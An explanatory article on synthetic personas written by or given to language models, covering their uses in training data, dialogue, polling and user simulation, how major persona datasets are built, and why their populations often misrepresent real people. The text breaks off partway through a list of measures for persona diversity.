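# Synthetic personas generated by language models, and how well they reflect real populations

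## What is a synthetic persona, and what is it for?

A synthetic persona is a description of a person, in text or a table, that is either given to or written by a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A set of personas meant to represent a group of people is called a synthetic population. Companies and researchers use synthetic populations because real people are slow and expensive to recruit. Harry and Feng (2026) report in *Personas Are Not People* that some companies and researchers already pretest surveys, products and messages on simulated people, and that some propose to stop asking real people altogether.

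*LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes a typical synthetic persona, a fictional man written by a language model. He is 27, was born in the United States and has Chinese ancestry. He has a bachelor's degree from Columbia, earns $185,000 as a data analyst at a marketing firm in Manhattan, and describes himself as a liberal, a Democrat and an atheist. He plays basketball, practises Mandarin and taps his feet when he concentrates. The profile also includes personality scores, such as 4.5 for conscientiousness and 2.5 for neuroticism.

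### Four uses for one data analyst

One use is to make training data more varied. A model that gets the same request for a maths problem a thousand times tends to repeat itself. If the request is for a problem an analyst might face at work, the model may write about cancelled subscriptions; if the persona is a nurse, it may write about drug doses. Ge, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas*, collected a billion personas from web text for this purpose. The public part, Tencent AI Lab's *Persona Hub* (2024), includes 50,000 maths problems made this way. The personas need to differ from one another for this use, but it hardly matters whether they are typical of real people.

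Developers can also use personas to generate dialogues for training chatbots. One copy of a model plays an analyst, another plays a painter with four children, and the two exchange messages. Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018), in *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*, observed that a chatbot trained on dialogue from many speakers becomes an average of them, with no consistent personality. A profile gives the chatbot a specific personality to maintain.

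In a survey, a synthetic persona answers in place of a person. Li, Chen and colleagues give the persona a multiple-choice question and instruct it to stay unbiased and answer as its profile implies. One question offers a choice between a cheap car and a more expensive one that is better for the environment. Asking a thousand personas and counting their answers produces a poll. The mix of personas then matters a great deal, including how many are Manhattan data analysts.

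The fourth use is to play the customer. A company that has built an AI agent for airline bookings can test it with a language model in place of real customers. A model in this role is called a user simulator. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in τ-bench, a test for customer-service agents. The simulator receives an instruction stating what the customer wants and chats with the agent, which can look up and change bookings. A program then checks whether the database ended in the expected state. With the analyst's profile added, the customer might want a later flight to Seattle and lose patience when the agent asks for his booking number twice. In *MatrAIx* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026), personas also fill in questionnaires, browse websites and operate phone apps.

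### What a language model does with a persona

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. It picks one of the likely candidates, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In an example from *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), "home" is more likely than "bananas" after "Can you come", but less likely after "Can you eat". A persona is a longer piece of text that, placed before a question, similarly makes some answers more likely and others less likely.

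Before releasing a model, developers usually train it further on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and the training makes the preferred kind more likely. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, set out why this narrows what a model produces. In the standard formulation, the best the training can do is to give answer *y* to prompt *x* with a probability proportional to

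π_base(*y* | *x*) · exp(β · *r*(*x*, *y*))

where π_base is the probability before this training, *r* is the reward the answer earns, and β sets how hard the training pushes. Because the reward sits in an exponent, small gaps grow quickly. Take two answers that began equally likely, one with a reward 0.1 higher than the other. At β = 10 the favoured answer is about 2.7 times as likely as its rival, and at β = 50 it is nearly 150 times as likely. So a slight majority among the raters can become an almost unanimous model.

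A second effect bears more directly on personas. Dierking and colleagues trained three models towards one side of a cultural disagreement, for example individualism against collectivism. The models got steadily worse at taking the other side, even when prompted to. A persona is the same kind of instruction, so it works only if the model can still follow it. The training was deliberately one-sided, so the result doesn't show how far commercial models have lost this ability.

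### Persona generation and persona simulation

Two steps lie between an empty file and a finished poll. Persona generation produces the profiles. Persona simulation comes later, when a model answers, chats or acts as one of them. A formula from Argyle and colleagues keeps the steps apart. Write *B* for a person's background and *V* for a vote. Then

P(*V*) = Σ P(*V* | *B*) · P(*B*), summed over all backgrounds *B*.

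Generation settles P(*B*), how common each kind of person is. Simulation settles P(*V* | *B*), how a person of that kind votes.

Suppose half the voters in a country live in cities, where 70% support the Greens, and half live in the countryside, where 40% do. The Greens have 55% of the vote. If a language model generates personas of these voters but makes 80% of them city people, the poll gives the Greens 64%, even if every persona votes exactly as its real counterpart would. Nobody will find the mistake by inspecting individual answers, because each answer fits its profile. Errors can also cancel. If the simulation also understates Green support, at 60% in the cities and 35% in the countryside, the poll gives the correct 55% even though the population mix and both levels of support are wrong.

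Li, Chen and colleagues argue that researchers studying bias have mostly examined the simulation and rarely questioned the profiles. In their simulation of the 2024 US presidential election, personas made only of census attributes came closest to the real result, while personas with free-form life stories written by a model produced a Democratic win in every state. The same model simulated the voters in both cases, so changing the profiles was enough to produce the landslide. The comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of how the profiles were generated, because a life story also gives the simulating model more text to react to.

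To fix this, Argyle and colleagues proposed silicon sampling, which takes the backgrounds from a nationally representative survey. This corrects P(*B*) but not P(*V* | *B*), which still has to come from the model.

### Right totals, impossible people

Repairing P(*B*) is hard because a population can have the right numbers of teenagers and high earners but still combine age and income in unrealistic ways. The table shows an invented town of 100 people and a synthetic population meant to match it.

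| Age | Population | Under $20,000 | $20,000–$100,000 | Over $100,000 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16–19 | Town | 18 | 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 16–19 | Synthetic | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 40–59 | Town | 6 | 34 | 20 | 60 |
| 40–59 | Synthetic | 15 | 45 | 0 | 60 |
| 80 and over | Town | 11 | 9 | 0 | 20 |
| 80 and over | Synthetic | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| All | Town | 35 | 45 | 20 | 100 |
| All | Synthetic | 35 | 45 | 20 | 100 |

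The totals for each age and each income are the marginal distributions, which show how common each attribute is on its own. These totals agree exactly. The cells inside the table are the joint distribution, which shows how common each combination of age and income is. But in those cells, every teenager earns more than $100,000 and nobody in middle age does.

Real generators seldom fail this badly. A more common mistake is to draw age and income independently. In this town, that would make 20% × 20% = 4% of the personas rich teenagers, though the town has none. Li, Chen and colleagues mention a persona with an income of $500,000 who cannot afford health insurance. Published census tables mostly give margins, and no table could give the full joint distribution of a detailed persona's attributes. A record in MatrAIx has 1,290 attributes, and even if each had only two possible values, there would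 be more than 10^388 combinations.

Grounding means taking a persona's attributes from real data, such as a census, a survey or an interview, instead of letting the model invent them. Grounding is usually partial. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) samples age, gender, education, occupation, region and income from census data, then uses a language model to fill in the rest. Only the sampled attributes have a statistical basis. For the analyst in Manhattan, a census can show how common 27-year-old Asian men are in New York State, but the model invented the details about basketball and tapping feet.

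A model's inventions are often repetitive. Mode collapse is a model's tendency to return a few typical outputs where many different ones are possible. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) measures it by checking whether the outputs resemble one another more, on average, than those of the target they should match. By that measure, some models produce outputs that are too varied on some datasets instead of collapsing.

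The right amount of variety depends on the job. Density matching makes each kind of person as common in the synthetic population as in the real one, which is what a poll needs. Support coverage makes sure that every kind of person appears at least once. *Persona Generators* (Paglieri, Cross and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, argues for coverage when the aim is to stress-test a product, because rare users with extreme behaviour often cause the worst failures. Suppose one user in a thousand responds to a health chatbot's advice by doing something dangerous. A density-matched group of 25 personas, the size used in the study's tests, would miss this kind of user about 97.5% of the time. A group built for coverage should include them, but its percentages can't be used to estimate how common anything is in the real population. *Persona Generators* points out that such a group can be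 resampled afterwards to match a real population, but this requires the real joint distribution of traits, which is usually missing.

### From five sentences to 8.3 billion records

Personas predate language models. They come from interaction design and marketing, where teams built small numbers of them by hand (*Demand-Side Measurement for Generative Engine Optimization*, 2026). Chatbot researchers took up the idea in 2018, when Zhang and colleagues paid crowdworkers to write personas of about five short sentences each for a dataset called Persona-Chat. In the same year, *Training Millions of Personalized Dialogue Agents* (2018) extracted personas automatically from users' comments, keeping sentences of 4 to 20 words that contained "I" or "my". Argyle and colleagues brought personas into social science in a 2023 paper in *Political Analysis*. They gave GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, first-person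 backstories based on real survey respondents and called the results silicon samples. Collections reached web scale in 2024 with Persona Hub's billion personas, and in 2026 MatrAIx reached 8.3 billion records, about one for every person alive. The collections have grown but are still not representative. The 743,010 profiles in *PersonaFactory* (2026) come from 177 countries, but they are younger, better educated and more comfortable with digital technology than the world population.

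### Four ways to reflect society

A synthetic population that "reflects society" may be one that contains the right people, one whose members hold the right opinions, one whose members form the right ties with one another, or one whose members behave as real people do. Success on one of these does not imply success on another, as several experiments have shown.

In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built each of 14,000 personas from the attributes of one real respondent to the European Social Survey, then compared the answers. Those from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had a correlation of 0.59 with the typical answer for the profile, but only 0.28 with the actual person's answer. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable. Real people's answers have a correlation of only 0.44 with the typical answer, so even the best possible guess from the profile alone could not do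 much better than 0.44. But the personas' correlation with the typical answer was higher than real people's, which means they were more typical than the people they were based on. This is an instance of flattening, which means showing the members of a group as more alike than they are.

Personas can also match a population's opinions but not its social ties, or the reverse. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos, 2026) placed personas based on American survey respondents in a simulated version of Twitter. No version of the profiles matched both the respondents' feelings about the parties and the cross-party ties in real Twitter data. With full profiles, the personas disliked the opposing party more than the respondents did, and almost no one followed anyone across party lines, an extreme case of homophily (the tendency to form ties with similar people).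 Deleting the statements about whom a persona loves or hates brought the feelings into line with the survey but left the network segregated. Deleting party membership and past vote as well brought cross-party ties close to those in the Twitter data, but by then the feelings were milder than in the survey.

A model can follow its profiles too closely. Persona adherence is how reliably a model behaves according to its assigned profile. Population fidelity is how closely the combined behaviour of a synthetic population matches that of the real one. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave personality questionnaires to eight models, each playing 1,144 personas. In the models with the highest adherence, personas assigned high and low levels of a trait scored more than six standard deviations apart. Personality researchers call a difference of two standard deviations "huge".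 The comparison is loose, since nobody assigns real people a level of extraversion, but a gap that wide leaves little room for the people with middling levels who make up most of any real population.

Behaviour is the hardest of the four to check, because it depends on the situation as well as the person. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that an AI agent's success rate on τ-bench's retail tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer, so those simulated customers cannot all be behaving like real ones. Harry and Feng describe a city that tests the wording of a flood warning on simulated residents. A persona that "distrusts authorities" will ignore every version, while a real resident may also ignore the city's text message but leave at once when a neighbour knocks.

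## How are large sets of personas generated?

No public dataset describes millions of people in full, so generating a million personas means combining real data with invented details. The personas range from census attributes alone to life stories that a model writes freely, and Li, Chen and colleagues divide this range into four tiers. The main methods differ in which real data they start from and how much they leave to the model.

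### Persona Hub: guessing who reads a web page

Ge and colleagues needed about a billion different prompts to get a billion different maths problems from a model. Earlier researchers varied their prompts with example problems, which kept the results close to the examples, or with lists of topics, which someone had to write. A persona can be added to almost any prompt, and the web has nearly endless material for making more personas.

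In the first step, called text-to-persona, the researchers show a model a passage of web text and ask who is likely to read, write, like or dislike it. They ask for as much detail as possible, so for a technical passage the model might describe "a machine learning researcher focused on neural network architectures and attention mechanisms" instead of "a computer scientist". The descriptions are only a sentence or two long.

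A second step, persona-to-persona, adds people who write little online and are seldom the obvious audience for a web page. Ge and colleagues gave the model a finished persona and asked who is close to that person. For example, a nurse at a children's hospital leads to a child, a shelter worker to a beggar, and a film's lead actor to a member of the crew. The researchers repeated this step six times for each starting persona, based on the theory that any two people are connected by six degrees of separation.

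The result was billions of personas, many of them nearly identical, so the researchers removed duplicates in two passes. The first pass estimates the share of distinct words in two descriptions that appear in both, and treats the pair as duplicates if that share is at least 0.9. Two descriptions of 20 distinct words that differ in one word score 19/21, just over 0.9, so one is removed, but two descriptions of ten distinct words that differ in one word score 9/11, or 0.82, so both are kept. The second pass compares meanings by using a model to turn each description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and removes personas whose embeddings have a similarity above 0.9. After a final filter for poor descriptions, 1,015,863,523 personas remained.

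Removing duplicates makes room for rare personas but loses information about how common each kind is. If the web text produced 10,000 nearly identical primary-school teachers and one lighthouse keeper, the collection would end up with one of each. That works for support coverage but not for density matching. The passage of text is also the only real data in the process. The model guesses the reader's job and interests from it, and nobody checks whether such a person ever read it.

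### What the billion personas were good for

In their main experiment, Ge and colleagues sent GPT-4 1.09 million requests for a maths problem, each containing a different persona. The price of GPT-4 kept them from using more personas. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, wrote the solutions. The researchers then trained Qwen2-7B, a small open model, on 1.07 million of the problems and tested it on MATH, a benchmark with 5,000 competition-level problems. It solved 64.9%, compared with 49.6% for the standard chat version of Qwen2-7B and just over 64% for two preview versions of the much larger GPT-4 Turbo.

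The score was impressive for a model of that size in mid-2024, but it is hard to tell how much the personas contributed. Ge and colleagues compared their model with other models, but not with a copy of Qwen2-7B trained on as many problems written without personas. GPT-4o scored 76.6% on the same benchmark, so some of the gain may come from imitating a stronger model's solutions.

Maths experts examined 200 of the harder problems and found 7 invalid, for example because a condition was missing. The researchers also compared problems generated from pairs of very similar personas, with a similarity of 0.9. Most of the resulting pairs of problems had a similarity between 0.6 and 0.75, so even near-duplicate personas produced fairly different problems. Problems were more alike when the prompt also fixed the topic, such as probability in finance.

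Ge and colleagues also used Persona Hub to generate instructions, the requests that users type to a chatbot. In the simpler method, a model receives a persona and writes what that person might ask. In the other, they took real requests from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and had a model guess what kind of person wrote each one. They showed the model a few of these persona-request pairs before giving it a new persona. They say this makes the generated requests more like those of real users, but they don't report measuring it.

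The researchers at first released only 200,000 of the personas because they worried that someone could use the full collection to question a leading model from a wide range of perspectives, then train a copy on its answers.

Later researchers have used Persona Hub for tasks that depend on the proportions of different kinds of people. *Polypersona* (2025) started from 200,000 of its personas, narrowed them to several thousand and used those to generate survey answers. Ge and colleagues had themselves suggested that companies could use the collection to predict reactions to a product, and governments to predict reactions to a law. Its construction does not support such predictions, because it contains no estimate of how many people of each kind exist.

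### Nemotron-Personas: census first, prose second

NVIDIA sets the demographics first and then has a language model write the personas, much as in *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*. The first edition of its dataset, *Nemotron-Personas* (June 2025), draws on US census data and on research into names and personality.

NVIDIA's *Designing Nemotron-Personas* describes four stages. In the first, a program draws a score for each of the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The program sorts each score into one of five bands, from "very low" to "very high", and attaches a stock description. For example, a conscientiousness score of 72 is very high, and its description begins "Exceptionally organized". About 38% of personas should fall in the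 "average" band on any one trait.

The second stage draws the demographics from a probabilistic graphical model, a set of linked probability tables. Age affects education, for example, and education affects occupation. Without the links, according to NVIDIA, the result could be a three-year-old surgeon who has been married for 30 years.

The third stage is the first to use a language model. The model receives a name, sex, age, occupation and location, along with the five personality descriptions, and returns a cultural background, skills, career goals and hobbies. In the fourth stage, a second request turns this material into nine portraits. Seven cover work, money, health, sport, the arts, travel and food, and the other two are a one-sentence summary and a longer one. The instructions require the model to convey cultural heritage through practices and traditions, without mentioning it directly.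 They also require it to avoid stereotypes, which may be hard to do at the same time.

One of NVIDIA's example personas is a conscientious 62-year-old retired electrician in Pittsburgh. The tables determine how common such people are, and the language model supplies any details the portraits add, such as the electrician's savings, favourite team or bad knee. The model must include "very specific health conditions" in the health portrait, although NVIDIA's published prompt contains no health data. The number of personas with diabetes would therefore show how often the model assigns the disease, not how common it is among Americans.

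The demographics are approximate too. In *Nemotron Personas (en_US)* (2025), the documentation for an extended American edition, NVIDIA acknowledges that it treats occupation as independent of location once education, age and sex are known. A 40-year-old man with a high-school diploma is therefore as likely to be a commercial fisherman in Kansas as on the coast of Alaska. This simplification is easy to miss because the edition covers more than 560 occupations and 29,000 postal areas. The edition also excludes everyone under 18.

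The advertised sizes can mislead, since the "9M personas" in that edition describe only one million fictional people, with nine portraits of each. By August 2026, NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas* collection had editions for ten countries: the United States, Japan, India, Singapore, Brazil, France, South Korea, El Salvador, Vietnam and Belgium. The Indian edition is the largest, with three million records in English and Hindi (in two scripts), and the Vietnamese is the smallest, with 100,000. The sources vary by country. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas-Brazil* (2026), for instance, uses census and labour data from Brazil's national statistics institute.

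NVIDIA also trains its own Nemotron models on this material. In one exercise, a language model with a persona plays a user with a task, and a second model practises completing it with software tools. NVIDIA also uses personas to vary the stories in logic puzzles and to help generate requests that a model should refuse.

Some projects add far more detail. *DeepPersona* (2025), for example, describes most existing personas as too shallow. But more detail doesn't guarantee that a model will distinguish the personas more sharply. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) had a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model answer the same questions in the role of many different personas, then measured how far apart its internal states were. The average distance was 14.38 for personas consisting only of an age and a gender, and 5.25 for Nemotron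 personas. The average for Persona Hub was also well below that of the simple personas. This evidence is indirect, since two personas can produce similar internal states and still give different answers.

### MatrAIx: 1,290 fields and a graph

MatrAIx, which Li, Hao and colleagues published in August 2026, generates its synthetic records with a program that draws every value at random and doesn't use a language model. Each record has 1,290 multiple-choice fields, including 238 on background, 210 on psychology and 387 on lifestyle, such as whether the person is interested in knitting or likes Spanish food.

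The program fills in the fields one at a time. Arrows connect each field to the ones it influences: age to education, for example, and both first language and region to English proficiency. The fields that influence a given field are its parents. Because no chain of arrows ever leads back to its start, the program can always fill in the parents first. Mathematicians call such a structure a directed acyclic graph. The probability of a value *v* is then

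P(*v* | parents) ∝ π(*v*) · *r*(*v*) · *m*(*v*)

Here π(*v*) is the prior, the value's share of the whole population. The adjustment *r*(*v*) raises or lowers that share depending on the parents. The permission mask *m*(*v*) is 1 if the combination is possible and 0 otherwise. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The program divides each score by the sum of all the scores so that the probabilities add up to 1.

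The adjustment uses published breakdowns. For each parent attribute, the program divides the value's share among people who match the persona on that attribute by its share in the whole population, then multiplies the ratios together. Li, Hao and colleagues illustrate this with invented figures for a persona from North America whose first language is English.

| English proficiency | Everyone (π) | First language English | North America | Adjustment (*r*) | Mask (*m*) | Score | Probability |
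|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 2% | 10% | 0.022 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Basic | 30% | 8% | 20% | 0.178 | 1 | 0.053 | 2.8% |
| Fluent | 25% | 30% | 35% | 1.680 | 1 | 0.420 | 22.4% |
| Native | 15% | 60% | 35% | 9.333 | 1 | 1.400 | 74.7% |

In the bottom row, native proficiency is 60/15 = 4 times as common among people whose first language is English as in the population, and 35/15 = 2.33 times as common in North America. The adjustment is 4 × 2.33 = 9.33. Multiplying it by the prior of 0.15 gives a score of 1.4, and dividing that by the total of 1.873 gives 74.7%.

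Without the mask, "None" would keep a probability of about 0.35%, so a billion personas with this background would include about 3.5 million people whose first language is English but who know no English. The mask leaves "Basic" in place because it is unlikely but possible.

The result, 74.7%, is higher than both of the breakdown figures used to calculate it, 60% and 35%. Multiplying the ratios is correct only if first language and region are unrelated among people with the same proficiency. They overlap considerably, so the calculation partly counts the same evidence twice. The full formula allows for this by putting an exponent on each ratio, which can weaken its effect. With both exponents at one half, the share of native speakers in the example falls to about 50%. The method is meant for cases where no source reports the combination directly, so there is often no true figure to use for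 setting the exponents.

Li, Hao and colleagues added an arrow where a source reports one attribute broken down by another. A language model also suggested pairs they might have missed, and people accepted or rejected each one. The finished graph has 6,999 arrows and 1,308 points, including 18 hidden factors, such as financial security, that tie related fields together but don't appear in the records. The arrows connect fewer than 1% of all possible pairs. Two unconnected fields can still vary together through a shared influence, but if no source reports a correlation, the synthetic population will often lack it. Some starting probabilities are design choices because published statistics don't cover every field.

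The original corpus had about ten billion records. The researchers removed 239,310 records that contained contradictions and about 253 million synthetic records that matched another record on 14 key fields. A final cut reduced the total to 8.4 billion, slightly more than the 8.3 billion in the paper's title. Only about 2.2 million of the remaining records come from human sources.

### The million personas that MatrAIx released

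The public release has a very different mix. Of its 999,847 personas, 400,000 come from the graph and 599,847 from six human sources.

| Human source | Personas | Origin of the values |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia biographies | 323,438 | Extraction by a language model |
| Stack Overflow's survey of software developers | 113,120 | Coded survey answers |
| Amazon reviewers | 97,915 | Extraction by a language model |
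| General Social Survey (United States) | 63,532 | Coded answers to 18 questions |
| PRISM, a study of people's preferences about AI | 1,487 | Coded answers and extraction by a language model |
| MatrAIx volunteers | 355 | Participants' own answers |

Fields without support in the source stay blank, so a persona from the General Social Survey has at most 18 of its 1,290 fields filled in. The Wikipedia and Amazon records can be fuller, but a language model has to infer details about the person from an article or a shopping history. Six human raters gave a sample of 100 extracted personas an average quality score of 4.135 out of 5. Even so, Li, Hao and colleagues caution that "human-grounded" describes where a record came from and doesn't mean that every field has been verified.

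People with Wikipedia biographies and software developers are not representative of the world's population. To compensate, the researchers chose the 400,000 synthetic personas so that the set's marginal distributions of age, region, gender identity and urban or rural residence would come close to published figures. They did not correct the other 1,286 fields, or combinations of these four, in this way.

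Correcting the totals in this way can distort the combinations. Suppose 450,000 of the 600,000 human-grounded personas are men and 150,000 are women. An equal split in a set of a million requires 350,000 of the 400,000 synthetic personas to be women. The totals are right, but 90% of the men come from human sources and 70% of the women come from the graph. Any systematic difference between the two kinds of record will look like a difference between men and women.

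### Synthia: life stories from real posts

A persona can also be based on one real person. Interviews provide rich material but are expensive, so Rahimzadeh, Moosavi Monazzah and colleagues (2025) used public posts from the social network Bluesky in *SYNTHIA*. They kept English-language posts from users who had written between 100 and 1,000 of them in two years. With fewer than 100 posts, the model wrote very short profiles or made things up, and more than 1,000 would not fit into its input. This left about 170 million posts by 650,000 people. The researchers randomly sampled about 3,000 of these users for their tests.

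They excluded replies and reposts, and removed account names, links, email addresses and phone numbers from the remaining posts. Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, then used each user's posts to write a first-person life story. The interests, opinions and events in the posts are real, but the model adds the narrative that connects them and fills gaps in the biography.

Age, income and education are often missing, because many people never post them. To estimate them, Rahimzadeh and colleagues had a language model read each story and answer demographic questions repeatedly, which gives a probability for each possible answer. They used these estimates to match personas with respondents in a real survey. If the estimates are wrong, the matched group will appear to have the right demographic mix without actually having it.

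Basing the stories on posts seems to make them more coherent. An AI judge, which the researchers had checked against human annotators, found contradictions in 18% of Synthia's stories, compared with 63% in Anthology, an earlier collection of life stories that a larger model invented without source material. The handwritten profiles in Persona-Chat had the lowest rate, 4%, but they are only five short sentences long, which leaves little room for contradictions.

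The gain in survey answers was smaller. Rahimzadeh and colleagues compared the personas' answers with those in two waves of a Pew Research Center panel, using a distance between answer distributions that is zero when they match exactly. The average distances were 0.35 and 0.38 for Synthia, and 0.35 and 0.43 for Anthology. The reference values for human respondents were 0.06 and 0.08, so both collections were far from the real population.

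Synthia also keeps the record of who follows whom, so its personas, unlike those in the other three collections, have ties that real people formed.

### Cost, privacy and control

The cost of running a language model largely determines how big a collection can be. Persona Hub needs a model to generate every persona and every maths problem. Nemotron-Personas needs two requests per record, although the extended American edition uses an open model that developers can run on their own hardware. MatrAIx's graph needs no model requests, and a record's values fit into 645 bytes, so billions of records are affordable. Its Wikipedia and Amazon personas cost far more because the model has to work through the 1,290 fields in 53 batches. Synthia's model writes only one story per person but first has to read an average of about 260 posts.

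NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas-USA* (2025) has the simplest case on privacy because it starts from aggregate statistics rather than individual records. NVIDIA promises "zero PII risk" (PII is personally identifiable information), though a fictional name and profile could still match a real person by chance. The risk is greater for Synthia and the human-grounded part of MatrAIx. Both projects remove names and contact details, but readers may recognise a well-known person from a biography without a name, and a detailed life story or an unusual set of follows could be traced to a Bluesky account. Persona Hub's one-sentence descriptions mostly fit many people, though a very specific web page could produce one that fits only the page's author.

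Probability tables also give developers more control than text does. With NVIDIA's software, they can request Japanese personas within a given age range, or have a model add a field about the gadgets each person owns. MatrAIx's designers can change one prior and draw the population again, although an error in an early field such as age will spread to every field that depends on it. Someone who wants elderly farmers from Persona Hub has to search for them among the personas generated from web text, and Synthia can include them only if elderly farmers post on Bluesky. None of these controls directly sets how much the personas' attitudes vary. Paglieri and colleagues optimise that variation by evolving the code of a persona generator.

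## Why do generated personas resemble one another, and what makes them more varied?

When a language model is free to invent people, it makes the same few choices repeatedly. In *The Impostor is Among Us* (2025), GPT-4o wrote ten personas, all aged between 27 and 50 and all with white-collar jobs in technology, business or management. The model alternated strictly between men and women and gave each persona a different occupation. But the ten included no nurse, farmer or pensioner, and many of them thought about much the same things in their free time as at work.

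### How much sameness have researchers measured?

*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models, using prompts as simple as "Write a story." At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. About half contained a lighthouse, and 26.5% had a character called Elias, a name roughly 900 times as frequent in these stories as in contemporary novels. *The Ghost Couple* (2026) found similar default characters on websites, where names like Elara Voss and Marcus Chen were attached to fake academics, expert teams and satisfied customers.

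*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of requests. It gave 100 open-ended prompts to each of 25 models, 50 times per prompt, and compared the answers' embeddings. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82, so mixing several models adds less variety than expected.

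The effect looks smaller against a fairer baseline. Jiang and colleagues used answers to unrelated prompts as their reference, which have a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2 because they share no topic. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) instead uses answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Those pairs have a median similarity of about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of them exceed 0.8. The pairs that Jiang and colleagues compared with their reference exceed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some real sameness remains. In a new set of metaphors for time, 80.5% mentioned a river, though sculptors, pickpockets and glaciers also appeared.

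Neither group measured how varied human answers would be, and people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. Personas at least have an obvious standard of comparison, the real population.

### Why the same people keep coming back

Generated personas resemble one another partly because a model favours likely words, and common settings discard the least likely ones. Describing an unusual person takes several unlikely choices in a row. If an unusual job, an unusual family and an unusual hobby each have an independent one-in-ten chance of appearing, all three will appear together in about one in a thousand personas.

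Preference training makes the likely choices likelier still. *Verbalized Sampling* proposes that human raters prefer familiar text even when it is no better. This adds a term to the reward in the formula for preference training:

*r*(*x*, *y*) = *r*_true(*x*, *y*) + α · log π_base(*y* | *x*)

Here *r*_true is how good the answer really is, and α is the strength of the preference for typical text. With this reward, the probability of an answer after training is proportional to

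π_base(*y* | *x*)^(1 + α/λ) · exp(*r*_true(*x*, *y*)/λ)

where λ measures how strongly the training holds the model to its original probabilities. It is the inverse of β in the earlier formula, which measured how hard the training pushes. Whenever α is above zero, the exponent 1 + α/λ is above one, and common answers gain at the expense of rare ones. Suppose a model would originally make 50% of its personas marketers, 30% teachers and 20% farmers, and raters consider all three equally good. With an exponent of 3, the shares become 78%, 17% and 5%.

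To look for this preference in real ratings, the researchers compared 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had scored as equally correct. The answer that was more probable under a base model, one without preference training, tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65 for two base models. Equally correct answers can still differ in quality, so part of this effect may reflect clearer writing rather than familiarity.

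Training also seems to favour agreeable characters. When Paglieri and colleagues simulated a car crash, personas from ordinary generators stayed polite and cooperative even after a distracted driver badly damaged their car.

A preference for typical text can't easily explain the name Elias. Hamilton and Mimno searched the public training data of OLMo 3, one of their four models, and found the name rare in web text. Even among the 78,958 stories used in the later stages of training, only 3.8% contained any of the 11 words. The share was 3.0% in the example answers that the model first learned to imitate and 10.9% in the material for reinforcement learning. Many of the other stories featured copyrighted characters or adult content. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that training steers models away from both, leaving the lighthouse keeper as a safe choice, but they haven't tested this.

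Requesting each persona separately makes the repetition worse, because the model writes each one without access to the others. Asking for an "unusual" persona may change which persona is most common, but the new one also recurs because every request contains the same words. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) identifies this as a general failure. A model may correctly describe how common each answer should be, yet its answers across many separate requests don't follow that description.

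### The customer with a landline

Whether a few missing people matter depends on what the population is for. Paglieri and colleagues used PlateMate, a fictional food-delivery app, as a test. One problem their personas uncovered was that some older customers need to order by landline.

A small density-matched group could easily miss these customers, like the rare user of the health chatbot. A larger sample helps if the generator reproduces the population accurately. If 2% of potential customers need a landline, 150 accurate draws would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. But a generator with mode collapse may produce these customers far less often, or never. When Xiao and colleagues increased their simulated populations from 50 to 1,100 personas, the answers covered little more of the human range.

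A group of personas built for support coverage doesn't show how common each trait is in the population. If five of 25 personas in such a group need a landline, the company learns that the problem exists, but not whether to fix it before lowering the price, which might matter to half its customers. Someone also has to decide which traits to cover, because a generator set up to vary diet and budget won't systematically vary how people use the telephone.

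### Persona Generators: evolving the program

Paglieri and colleagues chose coverage as their goal and built a system that searches for better programs for generating personas, instead of better individual personas. Each program, called a Persona Generator, is Python code that includes prompts for a language model. It takes a scenario (such as customers of food-delivery apps in London), a few traits to vary (the axes) and the number of personas wanted.

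The program first has the model write short sketches of the people one after another, setting where each person stands on the axes. The earlier sketches stay in the model's context, so it can make the later ones different. Separate requests then expand all the sketches into full personas in parallel, which saves time.

To score a generator, the researchers needed many subjects on which people could differ. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, wrote 50 questionnaires, using four established psychological tests as examples. The subjects include elderly villagers in Japan in 2010, Viking warriors, and mass unemployment caused by AI in 2035. Most questionnaires have two or three axes. The Japanese one, for example, measures community cohesion, adoption of technology and adherence to tradition. Another model, Gemma 3 27B, answers as each persona on a five-point scale. It answers each question separately,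 so earlier answers have no influence. The persona's average score on each axis gives it a position in a two- or three-dimensional space.

Six measures show how well a group of personas fills that space:

- coverage, the share of the space that lies close to at least one persona
- convex hull volume, the volume inside a sheet stretched tightly around the outermost personas
- the average distance between two personas
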